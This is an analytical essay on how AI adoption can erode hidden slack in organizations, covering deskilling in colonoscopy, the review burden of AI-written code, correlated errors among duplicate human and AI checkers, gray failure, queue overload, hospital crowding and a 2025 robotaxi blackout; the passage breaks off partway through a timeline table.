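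"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) mentions a concern that the automated plants of its day were doing well partly because the people monitoring them had once run the process by hand. The plants were "riding on" these operators' skills, which later generations would not have. Such expertise is a form of slack that an organization can use up for years without its results changing.

The best-known evidence that AI might have this effect comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths on the screen. A trial at the centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers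 compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the AI was introduced.

Their main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer. The rate was 28.4% before the AI was introduced (226 of 795 examinations) and 22.4% in unaided examinations afterwards (145 of 648). The difference was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

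The decline was discovered only because the AI was off on some days. A centre that used it every day would have had no recent unaided examinations to compare with earlier ones.

As proof that AI erodes skill, though, the study is weak. It was observational and retrospective, and nobody randomized doctors to work with AI or without it for three months. Budzyń and colleagues list a long series of limits themselves, including these:

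- Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI to 1,382 after it, so the doctors may simply have been busier.
- The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which could be partly a return to normal after a lucky period.
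- The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera.

Other results in the paper are also reasons for caution. The number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, found per examination hardly changed. On days with the AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the old unaided rate, although after adjustment that difference could have been due to chance. A change that affected every examination, such as a change in workload or patients, would produce the same pattern.

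Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. The researchers suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when they worked without the AI. If so, their performance might recover fairly quickly once they knew the AI was gone for good, whereas a lost skill would take practice to rebuild. The difference may not matter much to a hospital whose AI fails suddenly, because its doctors could perform worse at first in either case.

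Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short part of each shift, or giving them a simulator. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would rarely have to step in.

### Who does the extra checking

Programming offers the best evidence about who corrects AI's work, because programmers leave records of their corrections. In a typical shared project, someone proposes a change through a pull request, and another person reviews it before merging it into the main code.

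Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied what happened after GitHub previewed its coding assistant, Copilot, in June 2021. The preview officially supported only five programming languages, so they could compare open-source projects in those languages with projects in others, such as Java and C++, over the year before and the year after. Their data covered 2,755 Microsoft-owned projects and 1,699 contributors.

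Projects in the supported languages received 4.3% more pull requests, and the proposed code needed 2.4% more rework. The core developers, the most active quarter of contributors, reviewed 6.5% more pull requests, which is about ten more a year for each of them on top of 166. They also made 19% fewer commits (units of finished code) of their own, while less active contributors increased their commits by up to 43.5%.

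The increase in reviewing is the least certain of these findings. When the paper compares core developers directly with everyone else, the difference in reviews is significant only at the 10% level. The fall in core developers' commits is much clearer. It is about 30% in the same comparison, although the paper gives 42.9% because of an error in converting the coefficient. Xu and colleagues also couldn't see who was using Copilot, and the 2021 version was primitive by today's standards.

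A more recent study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), shows a much larger change. It followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The company met that goal in ten months, and by then AI was writing about 90% of pull requests. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

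| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. On these figures, the number of pull requests with no human reviewer comments grew about fourfold.

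Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and there was no sign of extra bug fixes in the two weeks after AI-written code went in. Merged pull requests, the company's chosen measure, reflected the gain in speed but not the thinner review.

Masking would look like this from outside, with human checking declining while the results stay steady. The pattern would be the same if the AI's code was good and the AI reviewers were catching most of the faults. He and his colleagues read their data as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and point out that their measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. The study does show that a company can lose much of its human review without its headline figures changing.

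Studies disagree on whether each AI-written change takes more checking. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of discussion over AI-generated code than over human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds of review, but AI-written pull requests attracted about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get through. Either way, the number of changes adds far more work than the extra attention each one needs.

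Using another AI to review code relieves some of the pressure. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that Copilot's automated reviewer made work easier for open-source maintainers. But after some initial enthusiasm, contributors submitted less than those in comparison projects. If future reviewers come from today's contributors, that could leave fewer people to check the code later. In a survey at a large multinational, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no correlation between using AI reviewers and having less trouble keeping up.

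Programmers complain about this work, which counts against the idea that it is invisible. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of surveyed reviewers called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a problem, and 25.9% called them a major one. Xu and colleagues mention that the open-source project cURL stopped paying rewards for bug reports in January 2026 because AI-generated ones were overwhelming its reviewers. Maintainers who publicly refuse the extra work aren't hiding the problem, but an employee with a target to meet may find it harder to refuse.

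Much less is known about the burden in other fields. *For the record* notes that studies of medical note-taking rarely measure editing effort, though in one simulation clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary detail in AI-drafted replies to patients can add to physicians' editing.

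### When people do better with AI

Still, people often do better with AI than alone. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopy by 8.1 percentage points. A hospital needs a strong reason not to use a tool that finds more growths that might become cancer.

The gains depend on the kind of work. Xu and colleagues cite another meta-analysis, by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which teams of humans and AI excelled at creating content. In tasks that called for judgment, as checking an AI's output mostly does, the teams sometimes did worse than the humans or the AI would have done alone.

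The gains also depend on whether the AI is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 difficult items, 46 of which the AI had answered correctly. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on those 46 but made no statistically significant difference on the 76 the AI had got wrong. That result is less alarming than the mammogram study's, since the help didn't measurably reduce people's accuracy where the AI was wrong. But those 76 items were the ones where human judgment was supposed to make up for the AI's weakness.

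An average across these two situations can hide what happens when the AI fails. Suppose staff get 85% of cases right on their own. With AI, they get 95% right when it is right and 45% when it is wrong. If the AI is right 95% of the time, they score 92.5% overall, and the company should clearly use it. If the AI's accuracy falls to 70%, they score 80%, which is worse than if they had ignored it. The break-even point is an AI accuracy of 80%. To anticipate this problem, a manager would need to know the AI's current accuracy and how well people do when it is wrong, and can't get either from the 92.5% average in the original trial.

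A manager would also need an up-to-date figure for how well staff do without the AI. Suppose that after a few years of relying on it, they get only 79% right on their own. A new trial would then show AI improving their performance by 13.5 percentage points instead of 7.5, because the staff had become worse, not because the AI had become better. Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that some of the benefit attributed to AI in trials in their own field comes from doctors doing worse in the examinations without it.

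## Duplicate checks that fail together or fail unseen

If one reviewer misses too many of an AI's errors, an organization can add a second. Suppose two clerks check every insurance claim and each misses 10% of the errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of errors will get past both (0.1 × 0.1).

Engineers have relied on this kind of multiplication since the 1950s. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains that it lets them claim reliability that no laboratory test could demonstrate. US regulators require every safety-critical part of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years and too long to test. If a part has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in some period, multiplication puts the chance of losing both it and an identical backup at one in 100 million. The result is correct only if the two failures are independent.

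### One cause, several failures

In June 1982, volcanic ash clogged and stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. The aircraft could have flown on one engine, and the industry had thought losing all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted at a lower altitude and the crew landed safely. In 1996, an Ariane 5 rocket broke up after its guidance computer and an identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other. The software on both had produced a number too big for it to handle.

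Reliability engineers allow for this with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that have a cause in common with its duplicate. Suppose a fifth of each clerk's misses have a shared cause, such as a confusing form that misleads anyone who reads it. Then:

joint miss rate = 0.2 × 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.1)² = 2% + 0.64% = 2.64%

The 2% is the errors that the form hides from both clerks, and the 0.64% is the errors that each happens to miss separately. More clerks hardly help if the same form misleads them all:

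| Clerks checking each claim | Errors all of them miss if misses are unrelated | Errors all of them miss if a fifth of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

Fixing the form would reduce the two clerks' joint miss rate to 0.64%, which is far better than hiring a third and a fourth.

A fifth is high by industrial standards, but plausible. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggested beta factors of 11% to 20%, depending on the type of equipment, where an industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. Results varied a lot between installations, and some had no shared failures in certain types of equipment. These figures are for valves and detectors, so they are weak evidence about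 two clerks who learned the job from the same manual.

Errors that both clerks miss also make the records less useful for detecting problems. When only one clerk catches an error, the records show a disagreement, but when the form misleads both, the claim looks the same as one that never had an error.

### Backups that die while idle

A backup can also be broken before anyone needs it. In 1995 the US Federal Aviation Administration criticized the Boeing 737's rudder controls because a rarely used reserve part could fail "silently". As Downer recounts, the aircraft might then fly for long periods "a single failure away from disaster".

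The risk depends on how often somebody tests the backup. If the backup fails at a constant rate λ, the chance it fails during a test interval of length τ is about λτ. The failure is equally likely at any point in the interval, so a backup that fails is dead for half the interval on average. The chance it is dead when needed is therefore about λτ/2.

At 0.1 failures a year, this is 5% with yearly tests and about 0.4% with monthly ones. If nobody tests the backup for ten years, the chance that it has failed by then is 63%. That figure comes from the exact formula, 1 − e^(−λt), because the shortcut doesn't work over such a long period. The shortcut also assumes that tests find every fault and that repairs are immediate.

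The same number also measures hidden downtime. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives an example in which a safety system with a 0.27% chance of not working when needed is out of action for about 118 hours over five years. If no emergency happens during those hours, nobody outside the maintenance team has any reason to know the system was down.

Adding a second backup helps less than one might expect. With yearly tests, squaring the 5% suggests a 0.25% chance that both are dead. exida, a company that specializes in industrial safety systems, gives a formula with separate terms for independent and shared failures:

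chance that both are dead = (λ₁τ)²/3 + λ₂τ/2

Here λ₁ is the rate at which each backup fails on its own, and λ₂ is the rate at which both fail from a shared cause. If a fifth of the 0.1 failures a year are shared, the result is 0.21% + 1%, or about 1.2%. So a single backup tested monthly is about three times as dependable as two backups tested yearly.

Many workplaces have a backup of this kind, a plan to do the AI's work by hand if it fails. The insurer might have such a plan but never have practised it. The last clerk who knew the old system may have left, a login may have expired, or the written procedure may describe last year's policies. If such a fault breaks the plan once every two years on average, a yearly rehearsal leaves about a 21% chance that the plan won't work when needed. After three years without a rehearsal, the chance is 78%. The fault rate is invented, and these percentages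 are only a rough guide because skills fade gradually instead of disappearing at a random moment.

A working fallback may still have too little capacity. Software engineer Marc Brooker (2019) asks whether a redundant component can handle the load once it is in use, since a standby database starts with empty caches and can perform very differently from the one it replaces. Similarly, clerks who can still process a claim by hand may not be able to process 10,000 a week.

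### Can more checking make things worse?

After the September 11 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the facilities less secure, for reasons that apply to many kinds of redundancy.

One risk of redundancy is that an added component can destroy the others. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan's example of a hypothetical aircraft on which 40% of engine failures, such as fires, also take out every other engine. If failures are rare and any one engine can keep the plane flying, a second engine cuts the risk of losing all power by about a fifth, but a third raises it to about a fifth more than with a single engine. For guards, the equivalent is an insider who helps the attackers.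 For AI, it might be a checker that has permission to rewrite the records it reviews and could spoil correct ones.

Duplicate checks can also fail because people leave the checking to each other. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis probe. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, yet it apparently flew with switches installed upside down.

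Sagan's remaining reason is that people take greater risks when they believe they have a backup. The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, four managers at the company that made its boosters supported a delay because of the cold, then changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that the critical joint had a second rubber seal. The cold had made both seals less resilient. This reading is contested, and other accounts of the disaster put more weight on pressure to launch or on NASA's gradual acceptance of risk. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review became less common as AI review spread. People may have skipped reviews because they saw the AI as a backup, or simply because they were overloaded.

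Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that no public data showed how strong these effects were. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards then work best, and six are useless. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard lowers everyone's remaining effectiveness by 15%. The force then does best with about five guards, at around 92% effectiveness, and never collapses. If the loss is only 5%, adding guards brings the force's effectiveness close to 100%.

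Ghaffarzadegan simulated all of Sagan's mechanisms in *How a System Backfires* and found that they differ in importance. Shared failures made security worse as the guard force grew. Shirking wasted effort and aggravated the shared failures. Risk-taking did no harm by itself but left the system more exposed to shared failures. Because a simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions, it does not supply the data that Bunn complained was missing.

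Research on high-reliability organizations, which do dangerous work with very few accidents, supports redundancy. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *Aircraft Carrier Flight Operations at Sea*, watched crews set the machinery that stops aircraft as they land. Each landing needs four correct settings for the aircraft's weight and speed. Crew members call out the settings, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening. By April 1987, the USS Enterprise had made about a million of these settings with no recorded case of a reportable error that led to the loss of an aircraft.

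That record is impressive, but it doesn't show how many wrong settings the listeners caught or how a smaller group would have done. The crews also had advantages that an ordinary office lacks. They trained constantly and knew each other's jobs. Units normally worked below capacity so they could take over from one another, and the most junior sailor on deck could stop flight operations without being punished for a false alarm. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later account of this research, stresses that such organizations need the right mindset and culture as well as redundancy.

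So Sagan and the carrier researchers may both be right. A second reviewer who understands the work and has time for it probably adds a lot, but one who signs only because policy requires two signatures may add nothing and could make the first reviewer less careful. Even the carriers were vulnerable to masking, since the researchers found the Navy "visibly reluctant" to admit that a unit wasn't ready until the situation was already serious.

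### When AI checks AI

An AI reviewer doesn't get bored or leave the work to a colleague, and it is cheap enough to run on every case. But it may make the same mistakes as the AI it checks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 60%, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. A firm that buys the two best models on the market may therefore get checks that are less independent than it expects.

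Later studies have found similar patterns in other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly in step. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

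Large panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

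effective votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more similar models could not raise this measure above about 2.6, while human annotators scored 5.79. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when less than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was still wrong about one time in 11.

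Average correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, although the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% figure rests on 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. No vote among the models, or system for choosing the best of their answers, could have got those 17 right.

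Would models from different companies help? They do a little, according to Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They tested pairs drawn from 15 open models on whether they would accept false claims. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

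In one version of the test, choosing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, that share rose slightly. The formula helps to explain why the benefit was so limited. If each model accepts 10% of false claims, the same reduction in correlation lowers the share that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving one model's error rate instead would lower it to 2.9% if the correlation stayed at 0.36.

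A more accurate checker may help more than one that is just different. Gorbett and colleagues also tried reading the models' internal activity instead of their answers. This reduced shared errors from 13.3% to 9.1%, almost entirely because this method was more accurate. Shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs of models, so a company would learn more by testing the two models it plans to use than by looking at who made them.

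AI checkers can still catch errors. In the same study, disagreement exposed about two-fifths of the more accurate model's mistakes. In the study of Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. So in about nine out of ten cases where the majority was wrong, some model had the correct answer. A person who looked into every disagreement could find many of these errors, although 15 models might disagree very often.

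These studies mostly had models answer the same questions separately. In a workplace, one model usually reads another's output, and Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors may be more correlated in that case. If so, the number of corrections would be an even poorer guide to the number of errors. Kim and colleagues found that AI models grading weaker models overstated the weaker models' accuracy, because the graders marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they shared the mistake. A company that uses a stronger AI to estimate its system's error rate could therefore get a figure that is too low.

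### Gray failure

A checker can also stop working properly while still appearing to run, a problem cloud engineers know well. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), most of them at Microsoft, define a gray failure as one that at least one user of a system notices but the system's own monitoring misses. For example, the part of a server that handles requests may be stuck while another part keeps sending the regular "heartbeat" signal that the monitor uses to check that the server is running. They report from experience that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents, but they don't give a count.

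An AI reviewer that has begun to approve nearly everything would fit the definition if the company tracked only the share of cases the AI reviewed. At He and colleagues' company, for example, 84% of code changes received an AI review, but that figure doesn't measure how many faults the reviews found.

Redundancy can make gray failure worse. In a data center, messages between servers pass through one of several core switches. The network routes around a switch that stops working, but keeps using one that silently drops some messages. If a request needs answers from 20 other servers and there are four switches, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one of the 20 messages passes through any given switch. One bad switch then slows down almost every request. Adding switches makes it more likely that at least one is bad.

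In another incident, on Microsoft's Azure cloud, a storage server was running out of space, but a bug hid this from the software that assigned it work. The server kept receiving data, crashing and restarting. An automatic monitor treated each crash as an ordinary one that a restart would fix, until it eventually removed the server. The remaining servers then had less space between them and began to fail in the same way, and the failures spread.

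Huang and colleagues describe a typical progression. At first, the system suppresses minor faults. Then users notice problems that its monitoring doesn't detect, and finally the system goes down and everyone can see the failure. Their main remedy is to measure something closer to what users experience, for example by sending test messages between servers, though too many tests can burden a system that is already working poorly.

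They also considered building systems that tolerate gray failures, but objected for a reason very close to the argument about slack. If a system hides faults without detecting them, nobody replaces the failed components, and eventually more have failed than the system can tolerate. For example, a service might keep three copies of every file and be able to run on any one of them. If nobody counts the copies, users won't notice the loss of the first two, and the file is gone once the third is lost.

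## Spare capacity and sudden overload

A team can run out of spare capacity even when nothing is broken and everyone is doing their job, if its work increases a little each month. The claims office's desk kept up perfectly until it was full because the example left out the variation in real work. With that variation included, delays appear well before the desk reaches its limit, and they grow slowly at first and then very fast.

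### Waiting times near the limit

Suppose a reviewer can check an average of 100 AI-drafted cases a day. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average time between a case's arrival and the end of its review is:

average time = 1/(μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of cases the reviewer can handle in a day and λ is the number that arrive.

| Cases arriving per day | Average time per case | Average number of cases waiting or under review |
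|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 days | 1 |
| 90 | 0.1 days | 9 |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |

Going from 50 cases a day to 90 adds 0.08 days of delay. Going from 95 to 99 adds 0.8 days, ten times as much, even though the increase in cases is only a tenth as large. At 50 cases a day, the reviewer has plenty of idle time to catch up after a busy hour. At 99, the reviewer can reduce a backlog by only about one case a day, so the backlog from one busy morning can last for weeks.

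Cutting staff has the same effect as adding work. If 90 cases arrive each day and a manager cuts capacity from 100 cases a day to 91, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion rises from 0.1 days to a full day.

The formula holds if cases arrive randomly and independently, one reviewer takes them in order, and nobody withdraws a case because of the wait. Review times must also follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. The figures change with several reviewers, but delays still rise steeply near full capacity. Delays are much shorter when there is less variation. If every review took the same time, the average delay at 99 cases a day would be about half a day instead of a full day. If cases also arrived at even intervals, none would wait until the load passed 100 a day.

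The formula also gives a long-run average, and at 99 cases a day the queue would take about a year to settle at that length. If daily arrivals rose by one each week, the real delay would stay well below the figures in the table. Managers would therefore have more time than the formula suggests, but a backlog that looked tolerable after a month could still be far below its eventual size.

The warning is visible in the queue, but only to someone who measures waiting times. A manager who tracks only errors could miss it, because a late review can be just as accurate as a prompt one.

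An ordinary queue recovers once arrivals fall below the reviewer's capacity. If a reviewer can handle 100 cases a day and 120 arrive each day for five days, about 100 pile up. If arrivals then drop to 90 a day, the reviewer clears the backlog in about ten days. This assumes the reviewer works at the same pace throughout, which is the assumption most likely to fail under pressure.

### When overload slows the work itself

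*Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) uses a simulation to examine whether the sheer number of routine interruptions can make an organization fail even when it knows how to handle each one. The paper starts from the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s on the runway at Tenerife airport, which killed 583 people and was the worst accident in aviation history up to then. One of the crews had been dealing with a diverted flight, a limit on their working hours, a drifting cloud and garbled radio messages, none of which was very unusual.

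In their model, interruptions join a pile and stay there until somebody resolves them. People normally resolve ten a minute. Stress is the pace they would need to clear the pile in the time they want, divided by their normal pace:

resolution rate = normal rate × f(stress)

The function f rises and then falls as the pile grows. At first, a larger pile makes people work faster, which shrinks it again. Past the peak, a larger pile makes them slower and more error-prone. The tipping point is the pile size at which their falling pace just matches the rate of new arrivals, and any larger pile keeps growing.

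Rudolph and Repenning then tried one-minute surges of different sizes. When arrivals doubled, the pile jumped, people sped up and everything returned to normal. When arrivals rose by 120%, people sped up briefly and then slowed down. The pile kept growing after arrivals returned to normal, and the system never recovered.

Uneven arrivals could also cause a collapse without any unusual surge. With an average of ten interruptions a minute and a standard deviation of one, the simulated organization coped. With the same average and a standard deviation of two, it worked normally for more than 50 minutes and then collapsed within a few. Luck played a large part in how long an organization lasted. Across 1,000 runs at the lowest level of variation tested, some collapsed after 78 minutes and others lasted as long as 15,000 minutes, or more than ten days.

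The difference from an ordinary queue is easiest to see in an office. Suppose the reviewer who can handle 100 cases a day slows to 85 whenever more than 200 are waiting, because people keep calling to ask about their cases. With 90 arrivals a day, a backlog of 150 clears in 15 days. A backlog of 250 grows by five a day, although arrivals are the same. It will go on growing until arrivals fall below 85 or somebody takes part of the backlog away. (These numbers are invented.)

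This kind of collapse would be hard to predict from output figures, because people resolve more interruptions than usual as pressure builds, so performance improves shortly before it fails. Rudolph and Repenning point out that people learn the wrong lesson from experience, since a bit more effort has always been enough before. The closer the average workload is to the most that people can handle, the smaller the surge needed to overload them.

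These results come from a simulation, and its curve relating stress to performance is contested. The curve, known as the Yerkes-Dodson law, comes from experiments on mice given electric shocks in a maze, and critics doubt that it applies to everything people have since used it to explain. Rudolph and Repenning reply that the evidence is better for situations people must resolve within minutes or hours, and that studies that fail to find the curve often examine stress over weeks or months.

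That reply is reasonable for a cockpit, but it makes the model a poor match for an office where AI errors build up over a year. The model also leaves out interruptions that don't threaten anyone's survival or standing, such as emails. In the model, people discover their mistakes immediately, but the most damaging AI errors may go unnoticed.

The exact curve matters less than it might seem. Rudolph and Repenning argue that a tipping point exists wherever unresolved work accumulates and the accumulation eventually slows people down. It would have to slow them until they finish work more slowly than new work arrives. Calls from impatient customers or rework after hurried mistakes could do that even without stress. Each office would have to measure whether they do.

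If a tipping point exists, the obvious remedy is to shed work early. Rudolph and Repenning give the example of a night on an aircraft carrier when five planes were waiting to land and three had mechanical trouble. The carrier sent the worst affected plane toward an airfield on land. That plane ran out of fuel on the way and its crew ejected safely, but the other four landed without incident. Losing the $38 million aircraft may have prevented something worse. An overloaded team doesn't have time to stop and think about such decisions, so Rudolph and Repenning favor rules set in advance, like the fixed hour at which climbers on Everest must turn back.

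### Deaths in crowded hospital departments

Hospitals provide better evidence, because they record both how full they are and who dies. *Stress on the Ward* (Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes, 2013) studied 82,280 patients with one of six dangerous conditions, such as a stroke, pneumonia or a heart attack, in 256 departments of 83 German hospitals. For each day of a patient's first week, the researchers identified the patient's most crowded night so far.

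They found that occupancy had no detectable effect on the risk of death until it reached about 92.5%, and that the risk rose with occupancy above that threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the threshold is 88.9% to 96.0%.

About 17% of the patients were exposed to occupancy above the threshold. Of these, 541 died, and the model attributes 78 of those deaths, about one in seven, to crowding. Those 78 were only about one in 55 of the 4,247 deaths in the study, so a hospital looking only at its overall death rate could easily miss the effect. Average occupancy would not have revealed it either, because departments were above the threshold on just 4% of days.

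Kuntz and his colleagues explain the threshold as the point where a hospital's slack runs out. As a department gets busier, patients fill the spare beds, managers pay for overtime, bring in temporary staff and postpone planned operations, and doctors and nurses work harder and give priority to the sickest. These measures protect patients from dying until there is no slack left. After that, staff start to cut corners even with seriously ill patients, and stress makes them more likely to make mistakes. This is very similar to the argument about slack and AI, with deaths as the outcome that stays flat while the slack lasts.

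One obvious objection concerns who is left in a crowded hospital. When beds run short, doctors send the healthier patients home early. The remaining patients are sicker on average, so the death rate would go up even if care were as good as ever. The study deals with this in two ways:

- The main analysis keeps patients in the data after they go home and counts them as having survived the week. Early discharges then can't shrink the group and push up its death rate.
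- A second analysis models discharge and death together, so that an illness too subtle for the records can affect both. It relies on two things that change a patient's chance of going home but probably not the risk of dying: whether the day is a Sunday, and how many other patients the department is discharging.

The second analysis found that unrecorded differences between patients influenced both discharge and death, but its estimated threshold of 92.4% was almost the same as the first analysis's.

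The researchers had no daily staffing figures, so they can't tell whether crowding was harmful in itself or because there were too few nurses for the patients. They also lacked reliable bed counts, so they defined a department's capacity as the largest number of patients it held on any night. The 92.5% is a share of that maximum, and a hospital can't simply apply it to its official number of beds.

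Deaths began to rise steadily above the threshold rather than jumping suddenly, and departments went on treating patients, most of whom survived. A line with one bend fit the data significantly better than a straight line, and it still fit best when the researchers allowed for as many as nine bends. So there is decent evidence of a threshold in these hospitals, but no evidence of the runaway collapse seen in the simulation.

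A threshold affects which kinds of slack are worth paying for. It means that a quieter hospital can take patients from a full one nearby at little or no extra risk. If risk rose in a straight line, the move would make the quieter hospital more dangerous by as much as it made the full one safer. Kuntz and colleagues estimate that pooling beds among neighboring hospitals would have prevented 27 of the 78 deaths. They also estimate that adding 1% more beds would cost about €1.37 million per life saved if the beds were staffed every day, but €0.79 million if extra doctors and nurses came in only on days above the threshold.

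By the same logic, a company with several AI systems might do better with reviewers who can move between them than with a fixed team for each. That works only if the systems don't all need help on the same day.

### When every unit is full

Pooling depends on somebody having spare capacity. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes what happens in a hospital when nobody has any. The title is nuclear power slang for a steam boiler filling completely with water. A boiler is manageable while it contains both water and steam, but when it goes solid, its behavior changes suddenly and becomes hard to control.

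Their main example is a large American hospital where a surgical team was finishing a routine operation:

- The patient couldn't go to the recovery room because it was full.
- One of the recovery beds held a patient who should have been in intensive care, which was also full.
- An intensive-care bed held a patient who was well enough for an ordinary ward, but the ward was full.
- A ward bed held a patient who was ready to leave and was waiting for a relative to drive him home.

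The relative's lateness held up an operating room, though on a normal day it would have affected nobody else. The hospital stayed in this state for about five weeks, and senior managers became involved in decisions about individual beds. In another case, doctors had already anesthetized a patient when they had to cancel the surgery because the intensive-care bed they were counting on did not come free.

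The trouble in these cases came from losing the spare beds that had kept each unit's problems separate. It didn't require anyone to slow down under stress. Cook and Rasmussen blame the loss of spare beds partly on modern management and information systems, which made hospitals more efficient by removing such buffers. They add that a full hospital may do better financially, since it spreads its fixed costs over more patients. A finance director could then see good results while the hospital became more fragile.

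Staff also begin to hide what little slack is left. A nurse might report that an empty bed is still being cleaned, or a doctor might keep a recovered patient in intensive care to save the bed for tomorrow's surgery. Each trick helps one unit but keeps the rest of the hospital full, and leaves managers with less accurate information when they most need it. Cook and Rasmussen support their way of thinking with cases, but don't measure how much more often accidents happen in a full hospital.

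### Robotaxis in a blackout

An AI system overloaded the people who back it up in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of driverless cars on the streets.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars sat at intersections while they waited.

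In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) gave more detail. The city's side of the story is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arriving at the substation have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
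| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests to Waymo's remote staff climb far above normal, and answers slow down |
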